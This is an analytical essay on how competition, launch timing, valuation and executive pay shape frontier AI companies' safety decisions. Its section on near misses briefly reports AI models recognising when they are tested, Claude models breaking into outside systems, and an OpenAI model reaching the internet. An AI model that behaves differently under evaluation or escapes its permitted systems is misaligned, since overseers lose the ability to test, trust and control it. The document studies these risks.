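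When the danger above the threshold is low, the only equilibrium, or pattern that neither firm would want to leave, is racing. When the danger is high, the only equilibrium is "pacing", in which the leading firm goes a chosen distance past the threshold and then pauses until safety or its rival catches up. At intermediate levels both are equilibria, so two firms could race simply because each expects the other to. Faster progress in safety and more patient firms both favour pacing.

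The firms in the model know how dangerous the frontier is. When the risk is unquantified, two real companies could look at the same evidence and disagree about whether the danger is low enough to make racing worthwhile. A company that thinks it is will keep going, and its more worried rival cannot rely on it to pause.

Secrecy makes pacing harder, because a firm can build a lead before its rival notices. Armstrong and colleagues found that knowing more about rivals increases the danger, but the teams in their model make a single choice, so learning that a rival is close only encourages them to cut precautions. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can also slow down after seeing a rival do so. Their model is more realistic on this point, because frontier companies release AI systems repeatedly.

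*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies how firms divide limited resources between speed and safety as they work toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental tasks. When more firms compete, the industry spends more on speed and less on safety. Above a certain number, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them.

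Competition can lead a company to build AGI even when it would prefer that nobody did. Suppose AGI would bring its developer $100 billion, but has a 15 per cent chance of instead causing a catastrophe that costs every company $1 trillion. A company with no rivals would expect to lose $65 billion by building it, so it would stop. If a rival is going to build AGI anyway, the company expects to lose $150 billion by staying out. Joining doesn't change that expected loss, but it gives the company an even chance of earning the $100 billion, which is worth $42.5 billion after allowing for the risk of catastrophe, so the company joins.

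According to UChicago Harris (2026), Bueno de Mesquita thinks this helps explain why companies ask for regulation while they keep racing. A rule that slows every company relieves each one of the pressure to keep up. The request can still be sincere, but critics cited by Fudenberg and Koh warn that such rules could mainly protect the profits of established firms.

Models differ on how rivals respond to one cautious company. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that competitors slow down if the company can credibly commit to caution. In Gan's model, the response depends on the size of the prize, and rivals react to slight restraint by speeding up when the prize is small compared with the rest of the labs' value. The prize in Gan's main scenario is exactly at the threshold where this stops, so rivals ignore slight restraint and slow down only if the company cuts back a lot.

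### Launch dates and shorter tests

*Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) examines when firms choose to release, whereas most race models deal with the speed of development. Two firms improve their AI systems over time, and the first to release gets more than half of the market. Each firm wants to launch just before the other, so both launch earlier than they would without a rival. Suppose a system closes about 63 per cent of the gap to its best possible quality each year, the discount rate is 10 per cent and the first firm gets 60 per cent of the market. By Qi's formulas, this modest advantage from being first shortens development by more than half, from about 29 months for a firm without a rival to about 9 months for two competing firms.

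The paper is preliminary and has not been peer reviewed. It assumes that a model becomes less harmful the longer a firm works on it. This assumption is reasonable for errors and weak safeguards, but longer development can also give a model more dangerous capabilities.

A company racing to launch first can save time by shortening its tests. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed its tests of GPT-4o for catastrophic risks into about a week to meet a launch date in May. OpenAI said it had not cut corners. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that some testers had less than a week to examine OpenAI's o3 model, compared with several months for GPT-4. OpenAI said automation had made its evaluations more efficient.

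Automation can make a shorter test as good as a longer one. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that in October the company completed an automated system for finding ways around its safeguards against biological weapons. The system was meant to match or exceed what all the participants in Anthropic's public reward programme had found. However, Anthropic judged its own success, and the comparison covers only one kind of test. The number of days spent testing is therefore a poor measure of care unless one also knows what the testers did. The clearer warning sign in the GPT-4o case is that the launch date determined how long the tests lasted.

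### Competition in the companies' own policies

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, and competition was a central reason. GovAI describes the company's main justification as a collective action problem. Catastrophic risk depends on every frontier developer, and Anthropic argued that it would fall behind if it slowed down alone. According to Firstpost, the company cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation in a statement to Business Insider. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said that stopping alone "wouldn't actually help anyone" if rivals kept advancing, a remark that Qi also quotes.

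Gan's scenario supports only part of this. In the model, one lab's near-complete restraint helps a great deal, lowering the chance of catastrophe by 18 percentage points. But that lab gives up almost all chance of winning the prize, which explains why a company would not want to restrain itself.

*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post whose author was not speaking for Anthropic, defends the change. It points out that the policy had always allowed Anthropic to revise important commitments if other developers did not follow similar ones, but concedes that readers could easily have thought the promise was binding. Commenters on LessWrong disagreed about whether earlier statements had promised a pause regardless of what rivals did.

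In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi reports that many outside observers thought Anthropic had broken its word, and that some now consider all such commitments worthless. He asks why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic could not keep. This loss of trust is serious if Fudenberg and Koh are right that firms sometimes race only because they expect others to, since a credible promise is one way to change those expectations.

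The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework contains a narrower exception, which lets OpenAI adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk landscape has changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. The clause may or may not remain after OpenAI rewrites the framework.

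A reasonable argument for such a clause is that withholding a dangerous capability prevents less harm if attackers can already get it from another company's model. But the clause also lets the least careful developer lower a more careful developer's standard. If several companies have similar exceptions, each can cite another's release to justify its own, and standards could fall step by step to a level that no company chose.

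### The argument for a cautious company at the front

Some people who worry about AI still want a cautious company to build the most advanced models. Such a company can study the strongest systems, show that safeguards are practical and give governments an example to base laws on. If it stopped competing, less careful companies would set the pace. Anthropic's chief executive argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the size of the risk depends on how developers build AI, including whether they will hold a model back "when something looks wrong".

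Some evidence supports this view. Thezvi, despite his criticism, credits Anthropic's original policy with leading OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt their own frameworks. A company with no advanced models would probably have had less influence on them. Still, a company gives up less by copying a framework than by copying a delay, and Anthropic weakened its own framework when competition increased.

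The cautious company also adds a competitor. In Gan's main scenario, two racing labs have a 53 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. A third lab raises that chance to 75 per cent if it races, and to 57 per cent even if it does almost no capability research. But Gan fixes every lab's safety effort, so a newcomer in the model cannot make discoveries that make its rivals' systems safer, which is one of the main benefits that supporters expect.

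Every company can argue that the world is safer with it in the lead. If three companies each believe this, at least two are wrong, but all three have a reason to hurry. To stay in front, a cautious company has to launch models often enough to keep its customers and staff, so it may behave much like the companies it wants to restrain.

Anthropic was able to delay a release in November 2026 despite competition. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the company postponed its next model by six weeks to develop stronger protections, and that Amodei said the delay could last longer if progress by January was unsatisfactory. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes this as a pause in the general release of new advanced models.

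A delay of this length only slightly reduces a lab's chance of winning the prize in Gan's model. Falling six weeks behind two level rivals would lower it from 33 to about 31 per cent. Anthropic was also under pressure from outside. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports mounting criticism from the AI safety community, which the company had once counted as its closest ally. OpenAI had already held back GPT-6.1 Astra that autumn after its own security incidents, so it is hard to tell whether either company was following the other's example or both were reacting to the same kind of trouble.

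## Valuation, fundraising and fixed spending

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Its initial public offering (IPO) raised $81 billion, the largest sum on record, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). OpenAI has put off its listing until at least 2027, but it also depends on investors, who buy its shares in private funding rounds. Investors in both companies pay mostly for future profits, many of them from unreleased models. A delay can therefore change a company's value by far more than the sales it postpones.

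### How a launch date becomes a large sum

On the day after Anthropic's stock market debut, The Business Times' *Anthropic’s post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* put the company's value at about 40 times its sales over the past 12 months. The article valued the outstanding shares at $1.2 trillion and the "fully diluted" total, which adds shares the company may still have to issue, for example to staff with options, at $1.7 trillion. The multiple of 40 fits the larger total. The smaller total gives a multiple closer to 30, which still means investors expect enormous growth. A supermarket chain often sells for less than one year's sales, because investors expect next year to look much like this one. Anthropic projected revenue of $190 billion to $200 billion for 2028, according to *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story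 in The Straits Times.

A price like this is sensitive to small changes in expectations. One per cent of $1.2 trillion is $12 billion. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a blogger's close reading of the prospectus, reports third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion. At that rate, six weeks of sales come to about $7.8 billion, or two-thirds of 1 per cent of the company's value.

The effect of a six-week delay on the share price depends on how investors interpret it. The figures below assume a market value of $1.2 trillion and a discount rate of 10 per cent a year. The two 5 per cent changes are only examples.

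| How investors read the delay | Change in market value |
|---|---|
| The company loses all its sales for six weeks, and nothing else | −$7.8 billion |
| All future profits arrive six weeks later | −$14 billion |
| Rivals permanently take 5 per cent of future profits | −$60 billion |
| The delay prevents trouble that would have cost 5 per cent of future profits | +$60 billion |

The first row overstates the lost sales, since a company that delays a new model keeps selling its old ones. That figure is still the smallest in the table. It matters much more whether investors see a delay as a lost lead or as good management.

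This also simplifies the company's break-even probability, G/E. If the gain from launching comes through the share price, G/E is the percentage by which an early launch raises the company's value. If investors would value the company 5 per cent lower for being late, its shareholders break even at a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe, whether the company is worth $100 billion or $1 trillion. If investors would value it more highly for waiting, G is negative and shareholders lose money from an early launch at any level of risk.

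Outside shareholders cannot order a launch at Anthropic, because the founders keep control through a special class of shares. But the share price determines how much money the company raises when it sells stock, and affects what staff shares are worth. Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each. If the price had been 10 per cent lower, the same number of shares would have raised $8.1 billion less, or slightly more than six weeks of third-quarter revenue.

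The temptation to launch should be strongest in the weeks before a share offering or a funding round. If the share price dips for a month and then recovers, a company loses little unless it sells shares during the dip, in which case it never gets the difference back.

### Computing commitments and usage-based revenue

AI companies reserve computing power years ahead. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments at roughly $800 billion, almost 12 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. If Anthropic paid this evenly over eight years, an illustrative assumption, it would owe $100 billion a year. Its annual sales would have to rise about 50% above the third-quarter rate just to cover that.

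Revenue is much less certain. Many business customers pay by the amount of text a model processes and can quickly switch to a rival. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Within about two weeks, Astra accounted for 13 per cent of the corporate AI spending that the expense platform Ramp tracks, against 8 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Fable. On OpenRouter, a service that directs developers' requests to different models, users spent more on OpenAI's models than on Anthropic's for the first time in more than two and a half years.

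High fixed costs magnify the effect of such a shift on profit. Anthropic's adjusted operating profit in the third quarter was about $1.8 billion, or 11 per cent of its $16.8 billion of sales. If it could not cut any of its costs quickly, an 11 per cent fall in sales would wipe out that profit. If half of its costs fell in line with sales, sales would have to fall by 20 per cent to have the same effect.

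This is a reason to launch, but a weak one if the delay would last only six weeks. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand before the offering, so losing every sale for six weeks would have used up about 6 per cent of its money. If training is delayed, the company can still use the reserved computers to serve customers or do safety research.

The spending commitments put more pressure on a company over several years than in the short term. A company that has ordered computing power for a business several times its present size has to find enough customers to use it, and will probably need better models to attract them. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as making "closing the loop", the use of AI to build better AI, the core of the business plan, and as warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this. A long pause would therefore threaten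 the growth that the company was counting on when it committed to the spending.

OpenAI has less financial room. In the second quarter of 2026, it had revenue of $6.7 billion and an operating loss of $12.3 billion, according to Financial Express (2026), so it spent almost $3 for every dollar of sales. The $122 billion it raised in March would cover about ten quarters of losses at that rate. This is a rough estimate, because the loss includes pay in shares, which uses no cash, and leaves out much of the cost of building data centres. The Rundown AI's *anthropic writes washington an ai regulation playbook* reported in June that OpenAI's infrastructure might require hundreds of billions of dollars in financing. A company in this position has to keep persuading investors that it is growing, and a successful launch is good evidence of growth.

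### Launches before the offering

Reuters reported on 18 September, citing three sources, that Anthropic was considering a new model to counter OpenAI's momentum after Astra. The report came six days after Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down and shortly before the expected offering. Some investors had told Reuters they were reconsidering whether Anthropic still led in selling AI to businesses.

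Anthropic then released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that the November release came ten days before the shares began trading. The dates are consistent with a company wanting to show investors its best products just before it sells them shares.

They do not prove it, because Anthropic releases models so often that one was likely to come out shortly before any offering date. Reuters described a possible launch rather than a plan to bring one forward, and one of its sources said the model's safety was part of the deliberations. Some investors also thought Astra was no great threat, because large companies change suppliers slowly. They expected the lead to pass back and forth among the main developers. If they are right, a company that launches six weeks late loses a few months' advantage but keeps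 about the same long-term market share, so the third row of the table overstates the usual loss.

According to Inc. Russia, which relays reports by Reuters and The Wall Street Journal, Anthropic's advisers and existing investors also argued that slower releases would not much harm the company's finances, since its existing models already brought in large revenue. Their argument is weak evidence because they had shares or services to sell. New investors had less reason to judge the company favorably, and Anthropic expected them to ask how a slower pace would affect its value. It had moved the offering to November to show them third-quarter results achieved in competition with Astra.

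The reaction to those results shows how high expectations were. Revenue rose by 45 per cent in three months, a pace that would more than quadruple it in a year. Mowshowitz calls this "not good growth" and reports that prediction markets, where people bet on future events, implied that the news cut the company's value by about 4 per cent. He thinks the fall was that small only because people already knew that Anthropic's models had been weak for a while.

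He also thinks the offering affected how Anthropic described itself. He reads the prospectus as playing down both the danger of AI and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, so that Anthropic sounds as much like a normal company as possible. This is one critic's judgement of a document that lawyers heavily influence. But if he is right, valuation can weaken a company's commitment to caution before any particular model is ready, because executives who have promised investors growth find it harder to hold a model back later.

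### What Anthropic delayed in November

On 30 November, eleven days after the debut, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a vast amount of data. In the passage of his essay quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei says that Anthropic moved this stage from November to January. Some headlines, including the one on Nolan's article in Fortune, said that the company had paused the model's release, but the model did not exist yet. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) notes that the current line-up stayed available.

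Anthropic had also paused some general releases. Amodei wrote of "costly delays" in launching models internally and commercially, according to a CNN report carried by Scripps News. Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models* reports that the company postponed some launches because its safeguards against misuse were not strong enough. Tech Trenches describes this as a hold on some newer models until Anthropic improves its misuse classifiers, the programs that detect dangerous requests.

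These held-back launches are better evidence than postponed training against the claim that companies tend to launch, because a company that withholds a finished model gives up sales today rather than a model it might have had next year. But the CNN and Entrepreneur reports don't give the names of the models or the length of the hold, so nobody can work out the cost from them. The hold was also only partial, since Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 had come out three weeks earlier.

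Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He says the main aims of the decision were to protect the model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned) from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it acts as people intend. He also says no safety or security incident prompted the decision.

Outsiders cannot easily verify the delay. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had finished one round of pretraining and was moving on to later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside the company saw the original November date, and that the company alone decides when the safety work is good enough.

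Other facts suggest the delay was real. Nolan reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff indefinitely to alignment, security and related work, and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. A company going through its normal cycle would have little reason to do that. According to Tech Trenches, the prospectus of 26 October had already mentioned a delay of "more than a month" to the pretraining of a new model. False statements in a prospectus can bring legal penalties, so even Tech Trenches believes that Anthropic changed something.

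Anthropic probably gave up more with an earlier decision to hold back a model it already had. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei said in October that the company had held back its Mythos model for four months. Tech Trenches gives the dates as February to June and quotes him as saying that the company likely gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Anthropic's annualised revenue still rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $65 billion by the end of July, though sales might have grown even faster with Mythos on general release.

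### What the rise in the share price can show

On the day of the essay, Anthropic's shares rose roughly 7 per cent when the market opened, according to Nolan, and closed up $14.57, or 15.9 per cent, at $106.45, according to ABC News. Based on the shares outstanding, the full day's gain added about $190 billion to the company's value, or about 25 times six weeks of its revenue.

At first sight, investors rewarded the delay. To test this, an economist would normally estimate the abnormal return, the part of the day's change that the wider market does not explain:

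abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

Here α is the share's usual daily return when the market does not move, and β measures how strongly the share follows the market. Economists usually estimate both from several months of past prices. Anthropic's shares had traded on only six earlier days, far too few for a reliable estimate.

Anthropic's shares had also swung widely in that time. On the first day they opened at $111.50 and closed 13 per cent lower. *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time* (Dina, 2026) reports that they were below the offering price by 24 November, during a sell-off that had taken the main American share indexes at least 10 per cent below their peaks. Before the essay appeared, they had recovered to $91.88, a rise of 11 per cent in a few days with no announcement of a delay to explain it. A recovery in AI shares could have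 added to the gain on 30 November, but if AI shares fell further that day, the gain would be more impressive.

Index funds were another source of demand. MSCI, which compiles share indexes, was due to add Anthropic to its global indexes at the close of trading that day, and funds that copy an index have to buy the shares in it. Dina cites an estimate by the analytics firm Intropic that such funds could buy up to 30 per cent of the shares offered. That would be about 290 million shares, worth $27 billion at the price before the essay. Funds often buy around the time an index changes, which fits the fact that the gain more than doubled between the open and the close. But traders knew about the change in advance, so some of its effect was probably already in the price.

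Rumours may also have helped. According to Nolan, people in the industry were saying over the preceding weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in using AI to break encryption. The company had not confirmed this, and some experts thought the claims were overblown. An investor who believed the rumours could have taken the essay as a sign that Anthropic's next models would be extremely powerful, and bought the shares because of the same capability that made the delay seem necessary.

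In the essay, Amodei also proposed laws that would slow every frontier developer, which could protect Anthropic's position. If the prospectus had disclosed the delay a month earlier, careful investors already knew about it, so the delay itself should have had little effect on the price on 30 November.

The price still suggests that investors probably did not learn anything that day that made them see a six-week delay as a heavy loss. If the delay alone had reduced Anthropic's value by 5 per cent, everything else that day would have had to raise it by 22 per cent to produce the observed gain, which is possible for a newly listed share but not likely. The gain does not show that investors would welcome a delay of six months or the cancellation of a finished model, or that Amodei expected the shares to rise when he made the decision weeks earlier.

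### OpenAI's postponed listing and the price of danger

In September, Altman told Fortune that OpenAI would not go public in 2026. He called it an "ill-advised moment" and said the company had work to do on safety and alignment. In June, he had said that it could be advantageous to delay an offering if self-improving AI looked close.

OpenAI also had commercial reasons to wait, which would have made a 2026 offering less attractive even if Altman had not been worried about safety. Its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, had told employees in August that it would be a public company in 2027, though she left open an earlier date. She said the $122 billion raised in March gave the company flexibility. Its operating loss had grown from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion in one quarter, which disappointed shareholders who wanted it to catch up with Anthropic.

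A company can also postpone a listing without postponing a model. OpenAI had released Astra nine days before Altman confirmed that the listing would be postponed. A private company has no daily share price and faces less pressure from quarterly results, but OpenAI still has to agree on a valuation with investors whenever it raises money. In September it was in talks to raise money at a valuation of $1.2 trillion or more, according to Hürriyet Daily News, up from $852 billion in March. Between those dates, it put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. The hold evidently did not deter investors, although Astra's success may have mattered more to them.

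Friar told CNBC on 15 September that slower releases of advanced models would not undermine OpenAI's business or its revenue growth. Even if the company stopped that day, she said, the amount of intelligence already available was "massive". She had an obvious interest in reassuring investors, but Anthropic's sales grew while it held back Mythos, which gives her claim some support. Astra's quick success is evidence against it, because it shows how fast customers can move their spending to a new model. Her claim is most convincing if every company slows down, since customers would then have no better model to switch to.

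The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya said investors would demand a substantial discount if the companies' safety claims were true. This is compatible with Friar's point, because she was talking about what a company loses by going slowly and he was talking about what it loses from the danger itself. If a company has a 10 per cent chance of losing its whole value, and investors have not yet allowed for this, its shares should fall by about 10 per cent when they do, which for Anthropic would be $120 billion.

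Such a discount would give a company a financial reason to be careful. If a six-week delay cut the chance of ruin from 10 to 9 per cent, it would add $12 billion to Anthropic's expected value, almost as much as the $14 billion the company would lose if all its profits arrived six weeks later. Part of the rise on 30 November could reflect this reasoning.

The discount is hard to find in actual prices. Brad Gerstner, whose firm has invested in both companies, spoke of a "huge appetite" for the leaders in AI. Anthropic's offering price did imply a value of roughly $1.5 trillion on a fully diluted basis, less than the earlier expectations of about $2 trillion reported by Inc. Russia. But the third-quarter results and the fall in technology shares could explain that gap without any fear of catastrophe.

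Even investors who took the risk of AI killing everyone seriously might not demand much of a discount for it. A lawsuit or a government ban would hurt Anthropic's shares but not other companies' shares, so an investor can avoid that risk by buying something else. If AI killed everyone, shares in a supermarket chain would be worthless too, so selling Anthropic to buy them would offer no protection. Share prices therefore give a company almost no reason to avoid a catastrophe that would ruin everyone, although they can discourage it from taking risks that would ruin only itself.

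## Executives' reputation and pay

Share prices give a company little reason to avoid a catastrophe that would ruin everyone. But the executives who decide on a release have reputations and careers to protect. Whether that makes them more careful depends on what other people can see afterwards.

### Blame for delay

A chief executive with a finished model that may be dangerous can launch it now or wait until better safeguards are ready.

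| | The model is dangerous | The model is not dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| She launches | Catastrophe and blame | Revenue and praise |
| She delays | Disaster averted, ground lost to rivals | Ground lost to rivals |

When an executive delays a launch, outsiders cannot tell whether the delay prevented a catastrophe or was unnecessary, because in both cases the model comes out late and nothing terrible happens. Investors and staff blame her for falling behind competitors, and she cannot prove that the delay prevented anything.

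As a rough calculation, suppose a launch that goes well puts an executive's career one year ahead, a delay sets it back one year, and a catastrophe sets it back 20. If p is the chance that launching causes a catastrophe, launching is worth (1 − p) − 20p, or 1 − 21p, and delaying is worth −1. She launches whenever p is below 2/21, or 9.5 per cent. If nobody blamed her for delaying, her limit would be 1/21, or 4.8 per cent, so blame for delay doubles the risk she accepts. If averting a disaster earned her ten years of credit, her limit would fall from 9.5 to 6.5 per cent, but people who cannot tell a useful delay from a needless one are unlikely to give her that credit.

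Politicians also get little credit for preventing disasters. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared American disaster spending with election results. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief after a disaster but not for spending on preparedness, although each dollar of preparedness saved an estimated $15 in later damage. A company's directors know more about its models than most voters know about flood defences, so they may give an executive more credit for caution.

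### Drug regulators get the opposite blame

Officials at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) face the same four outcomes when they decide whether to approve a medicine, but unlike AI executives, they get most of their blame for approving something harmful. Journalists can interview the victims of a harmful drug. When a good drug arrives two years late, the families of patients who died waiting rarely know that it would have saved them.

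Henry Miller led the FDA team that reviewed genetically engineered human insulin in 1982. He later recalled that the team was ready to approve it after four months, although reviews usually took more than two and a half years. His supervisor agreed that the evidence was good but refused to sign, because a quick approval would look bad if anything went wrong.

Miller became a critic of the agency, but there is broader evidence too. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) calculated which standard of proof would harm patients least. The usual standard gives a drug that does not work a 2.5 per cent chance of approval. For pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal and had no good treatment, the best figure was about 24 to 28 per cent. The FDA was therefore much too cautious for the most desperate patients, but slightly too lenient for prostate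 cancer, where the best figure was 1.2 to 1.5 per cent.

In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees in return for meeting review deadlines. *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (Philipson et al., 2008) estimated that the faster reviews saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, and that drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons caused the loss of at most about 56,000. This suggests that the earlier, slower reviews did more harm than good.

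The FDA's review deadlines also made slowness easier to see and blame. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that drugs approved in the two months before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later, although FDA staff disputed the data. The same officials may therefore become less careful about safety when people start to notice delays.

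Customers notice within weeks when an AI company's model is late, which puts the company in the opposite position from the FDA before 1992. The company also earns money from a launch, whereas an FDA reviewer earns nothing from a drug's sales. The comparison therefore cannot show how much of the company's tendency to launch comes from fear of blame and how much from money.

### Rewards before the evidence

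If an AI company's releases carry a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe each year, the chance of five years without one is 0.99⁵, or about 95 per cent. During those years, the executives collect their pay, their shares rise and they build a reputation for good judgement. They will probably be rewarded long before anyone finds out whether the risk was acceptable.

Observers also learn very little from five years without a catastrophe. Suppose a director initially thinks the annual risk is equally likely to be 1 per cent or 0.01 per cent. The probability of five years without a catastrophe is 95.1 per cent if the annual risk is 1 per cent, and 99.95 per cent if it is 0.01 per cent. By Bayes' rule, the director should still think there is a 49 per cent chance that the annual risk is 1 per cent.

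Fund managers can exploit this problem deliberately, as Foster and Young showed in *Gaming Performance Fees by Portfolio Managers* (2010). Suppose a manager with no skill secretly makes a bet that has a 10 per cent chance each year of losing everything, and otherwise earns 11 per cent. The bet gains nothing on average, but the manager has a 59 per cent chance of five excellent years in a row, and collects performance fees in each. Deferred or recoverable pay would help only if the loss came while the company could still withhold or reclaim the money.

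The comparison with AI is imperfect. The fund manager knows about the bet, while an AI executive may believe that her models are safe. Incidents short of catastrophe, such as the attack on Hugging Face, can also give AI companies early evidence that safeguards are weak.

### How warning signs become acceptable

People can also draw the wrong lesson from a near miss. *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), by the sociologist Diane Vaughan, describes how this happened at NASA. In 1981, after the space shuttle's second flight, engineers found that hot gas had damaged one of the rubber rings that sealed the joints of its booster rockets. They investigated and judged the risk acceptable. More damage appeared on later flights, but the shuttles kept returning safely, and the engineers gradually came to treat the damage as normal, even though the original design did not allow it.

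The night before Challenger's launch in January 1986 was unusually cold, and engineers at the company that made its boosters advised waiting. One of them, Roger Boisjoly, later testified that he had no data to quantify his concern, and knew only that the cold was "away from goodness in the current data base". Managers overruled the engineers, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. Vaughan concluded that the managers had mostly followed NASA's normal procedures, under which the agency had come to accept more and more danger over several years, and that they had not knowingly gambled with the crew's lives.

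NASA had estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle, but they varied widely. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the Challenger accident, found that they ranged from about 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers. The shuttle programme eventually lost 2 of 135 flights, or about 1 in 68.

Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, found the same tendency in experiments. Participants judged a manager whose space mission escaped disaster by luck about as favourably as one whose mission went well. People who knew about earlier near misses also took more risks.

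Something similar may be happening with AI models that recognise when someone is testing them. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026, called this "just a daily fact of working with these AIs" (Mills, 2026, in *Scoop*). Companies keep releasing models even though this makes their tests less reliable. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, lists a related criticism by the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin. After Claude models had broken into outside systems, Anthropic wrote to Congress that the incidents were best understood as a result of misconfigured tests, rather than evidence that the models had bad aims. It later walked the letter back.

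The misconfiguration was real, however, and engineers are right to fix the immediate cause of an accident. AI companies also reacted more strongly than NASA, which kept flying with damaged rings. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its strongest models for 11 days after one of them reached the internet. The events of 2026 therefore do not establish that AI companies are becoming used to warning signs, though it is plausible.

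### Being wrong together

An executive can also protect her reputation by doing what her rivals do. Scharfstein and Stein (1990) explained why in *Herd Behavior and Investment*. In their model, some managers are skilled and others are not, and nobody, including the managers themselves, knows which are which. Skilled managers tend to receive the same information, while the others receive random noise. Two managers who make the same decision are therefore more likely to be skilled than two who decide differently.

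For example, suppose half of all managers are able. They all receive the same signal, which is right 80 per cent of the time, while each of the others is right half the time by chance. If observers assume that two managers each followed their own information, they should put the chance that one of them is able at these levels:

| Her decision | The other manager made the same decision | The other manager made the opposite decision |
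|---|---|---|
| Right | 65 per cent | 53 per cent |
| Wrong | 46 per cent | 13 per cent |

A manager's reputation falls by 4 percentage points if she and the other manager are both wrong, but by 37 if she alone is wrong. She therefore has a reason to copy the other manager even when her own information supports a different choice.

In *Career Concerns of Mutual Fund Managers*, Chevalier and Ellison (1999) found that younger managers were more likely to lose their jobs if they invested unconventionally, and that they tended to choose more conventional portfolios.

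The claim that AI executives think this way is conjecture. The founders who run AI companies are harder to fire than a young fund manager. A catastrophe would also probably start with one company's model, although that company could point out that its rivals had released similar ones. Herding can even favour caution. After OpenAI and Anthropic had held models back in the autumn of 2026, a third company that launched a similar model and caused serious harm would have been the only one to make that mistake.

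### Options and risk-taking

Many companies pay executives partly in stock options, which give the holder the right to buy shares later at a fixed price. Suppose an executive has an option to buy a share at its current price of $100. If she takes a gamble that is equally likely to move the share price to $150 or $50, the option will end up worth either $50 or nothing. On average, shareholders gain nothing from the gamble, but she gains $25. But a risk-averse executive with much of her wealth in the company may become more cautious when given more options, so theory alone does not settle whether options encourage risk-taking.

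The effect of stock options on executives' risk-taking is hard to measure because companies that want to take risks may also choose to pay in options. In *How Do Quasi-Random Option Grants Affect CEO Risk-Taking?*, Shue and Townsend (2017) studied companies that set option grants for several years at a time. These grants often jump when a new plan begins, and the timing of the jump depends on the old schedule rather than on how much risk the company currently wants to take. They found that a 10 per cent increase in new options raised the volatility of the company's shares by 2.8 to 4.2 per cent, for example from 40 per cent a year to between 41.1 and 41.7 per cent.

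Most of the increase came from extra borrowing, which is very different from releasing a dangerous product. *Throwing Caution to the Wind* (Wowak, Mannor and Wowak, 2015) is closer to that decision. It found more product safety problems at companies whose chief executives received more of their pay in options, though the relationship was weaker for founders and long-serving executives. This is only a correlation, and fast-growing companies might both use more options and have more recalls.

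American companies cut their use of stock options sharply after a 2005 accounting change made options look more expensive. *Stock Options and Managerial Incentives for Risk Taking* (Hayes, Lemmon and Qiu, 2012) found little sign that the companies then invested or borrowed more cautiously, which is evidence against a large effect of options on risk-taking. Overall, options probably increase some kinds of risk-taking, but no study has measured their effect on a decision to release an AI model.

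### What executives and staff own

AI company leaders have very different stakes. Before Anthropic's shares began trading, Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president, were each worth just over $14 billion, according to Forbes figures in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*. By the afternoon of the first day of trading, they were worth $22.7 billion and $22.8 billion. The company's founders have said they will give 80 per cent of their equity to philanthropy, but the commitment is voluntary.

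If nearly all of Dario Amodei's wealth is in Anthropic shares, a 5 per cent fall in the share price would cost him about $1.1 billion, or $230 million after the donations he has pledged. He would hardly notice the difference in his daily life. But a founder who wants to give money away can do more good if the shares are worth more, so the pledge does not remove the financial incentive.

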